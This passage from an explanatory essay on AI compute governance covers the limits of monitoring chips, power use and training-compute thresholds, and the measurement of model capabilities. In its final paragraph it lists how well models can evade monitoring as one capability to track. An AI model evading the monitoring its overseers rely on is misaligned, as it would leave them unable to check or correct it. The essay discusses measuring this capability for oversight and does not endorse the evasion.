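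Better distributed training could make the limits obsolete before then. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites research from Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed for training about a hundredfold, and concludes that fixed sets may soon lose much of their value. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful because gradients are still much larger than text. But they acknowledge that developers may come to spend most of their training compute generating data for models to learn from. A pod limited to text generation could do that work freely, and inspectors would wrongly certify it as harmless.

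### What a cluster's size leaves open

A complete count of a site's chips puts an upper bound on its computing power but doesn't show what the owner uses it for. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest runs cloud services and recommendation systems, in buildings that look the same in images as those used by AI developers.

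Swings in power use can suggest that a cluster is training a model, but operators can smooth them out. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. A company might report, for example, that 64% goes to research on more capable models and 19% to serving customers.

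Capability is even harder to infer. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 training operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with less compute than that, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

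A run of 10^26 operations doesn't need a conspicuous site. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, the 100-megawatt GB200 and CloudMatrix384 sites would finish one in 27 and 61 days. Over 100 days, the same run would need only 27 megawatts with GB200 or 61 megawatts with CloudMatrix384, and Epoch AI is most likely to miss sites in this range.

The disclosure is less alarming for monitoring than it might seem, for two reasons. First, the word "most" allows for some larger runs. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov suspects that Anthropic's strongest models were trained in such runs. Second, Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for producing training data. A company therefore needs far more chips to stay at the frontier than its final training run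 uses, and large sites still help show which companies can do so.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), explains that reproducing an existing capability becomes cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third each year, this change would offset only about two years of progress. It would also make the rule cover much smaller machines, since 16 GB200 racks can perform 10^25 operations in 100 days.

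A model's first stage of training also doesn't determine how capable it becomes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to an OpenAI proposal to set limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because reinforcement learning had improved the later ones. Anthropic proposes tracking the finished models' abilities, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to AI research. Outside evaluators need access to the companies' unreleased models to test these, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to provide it.
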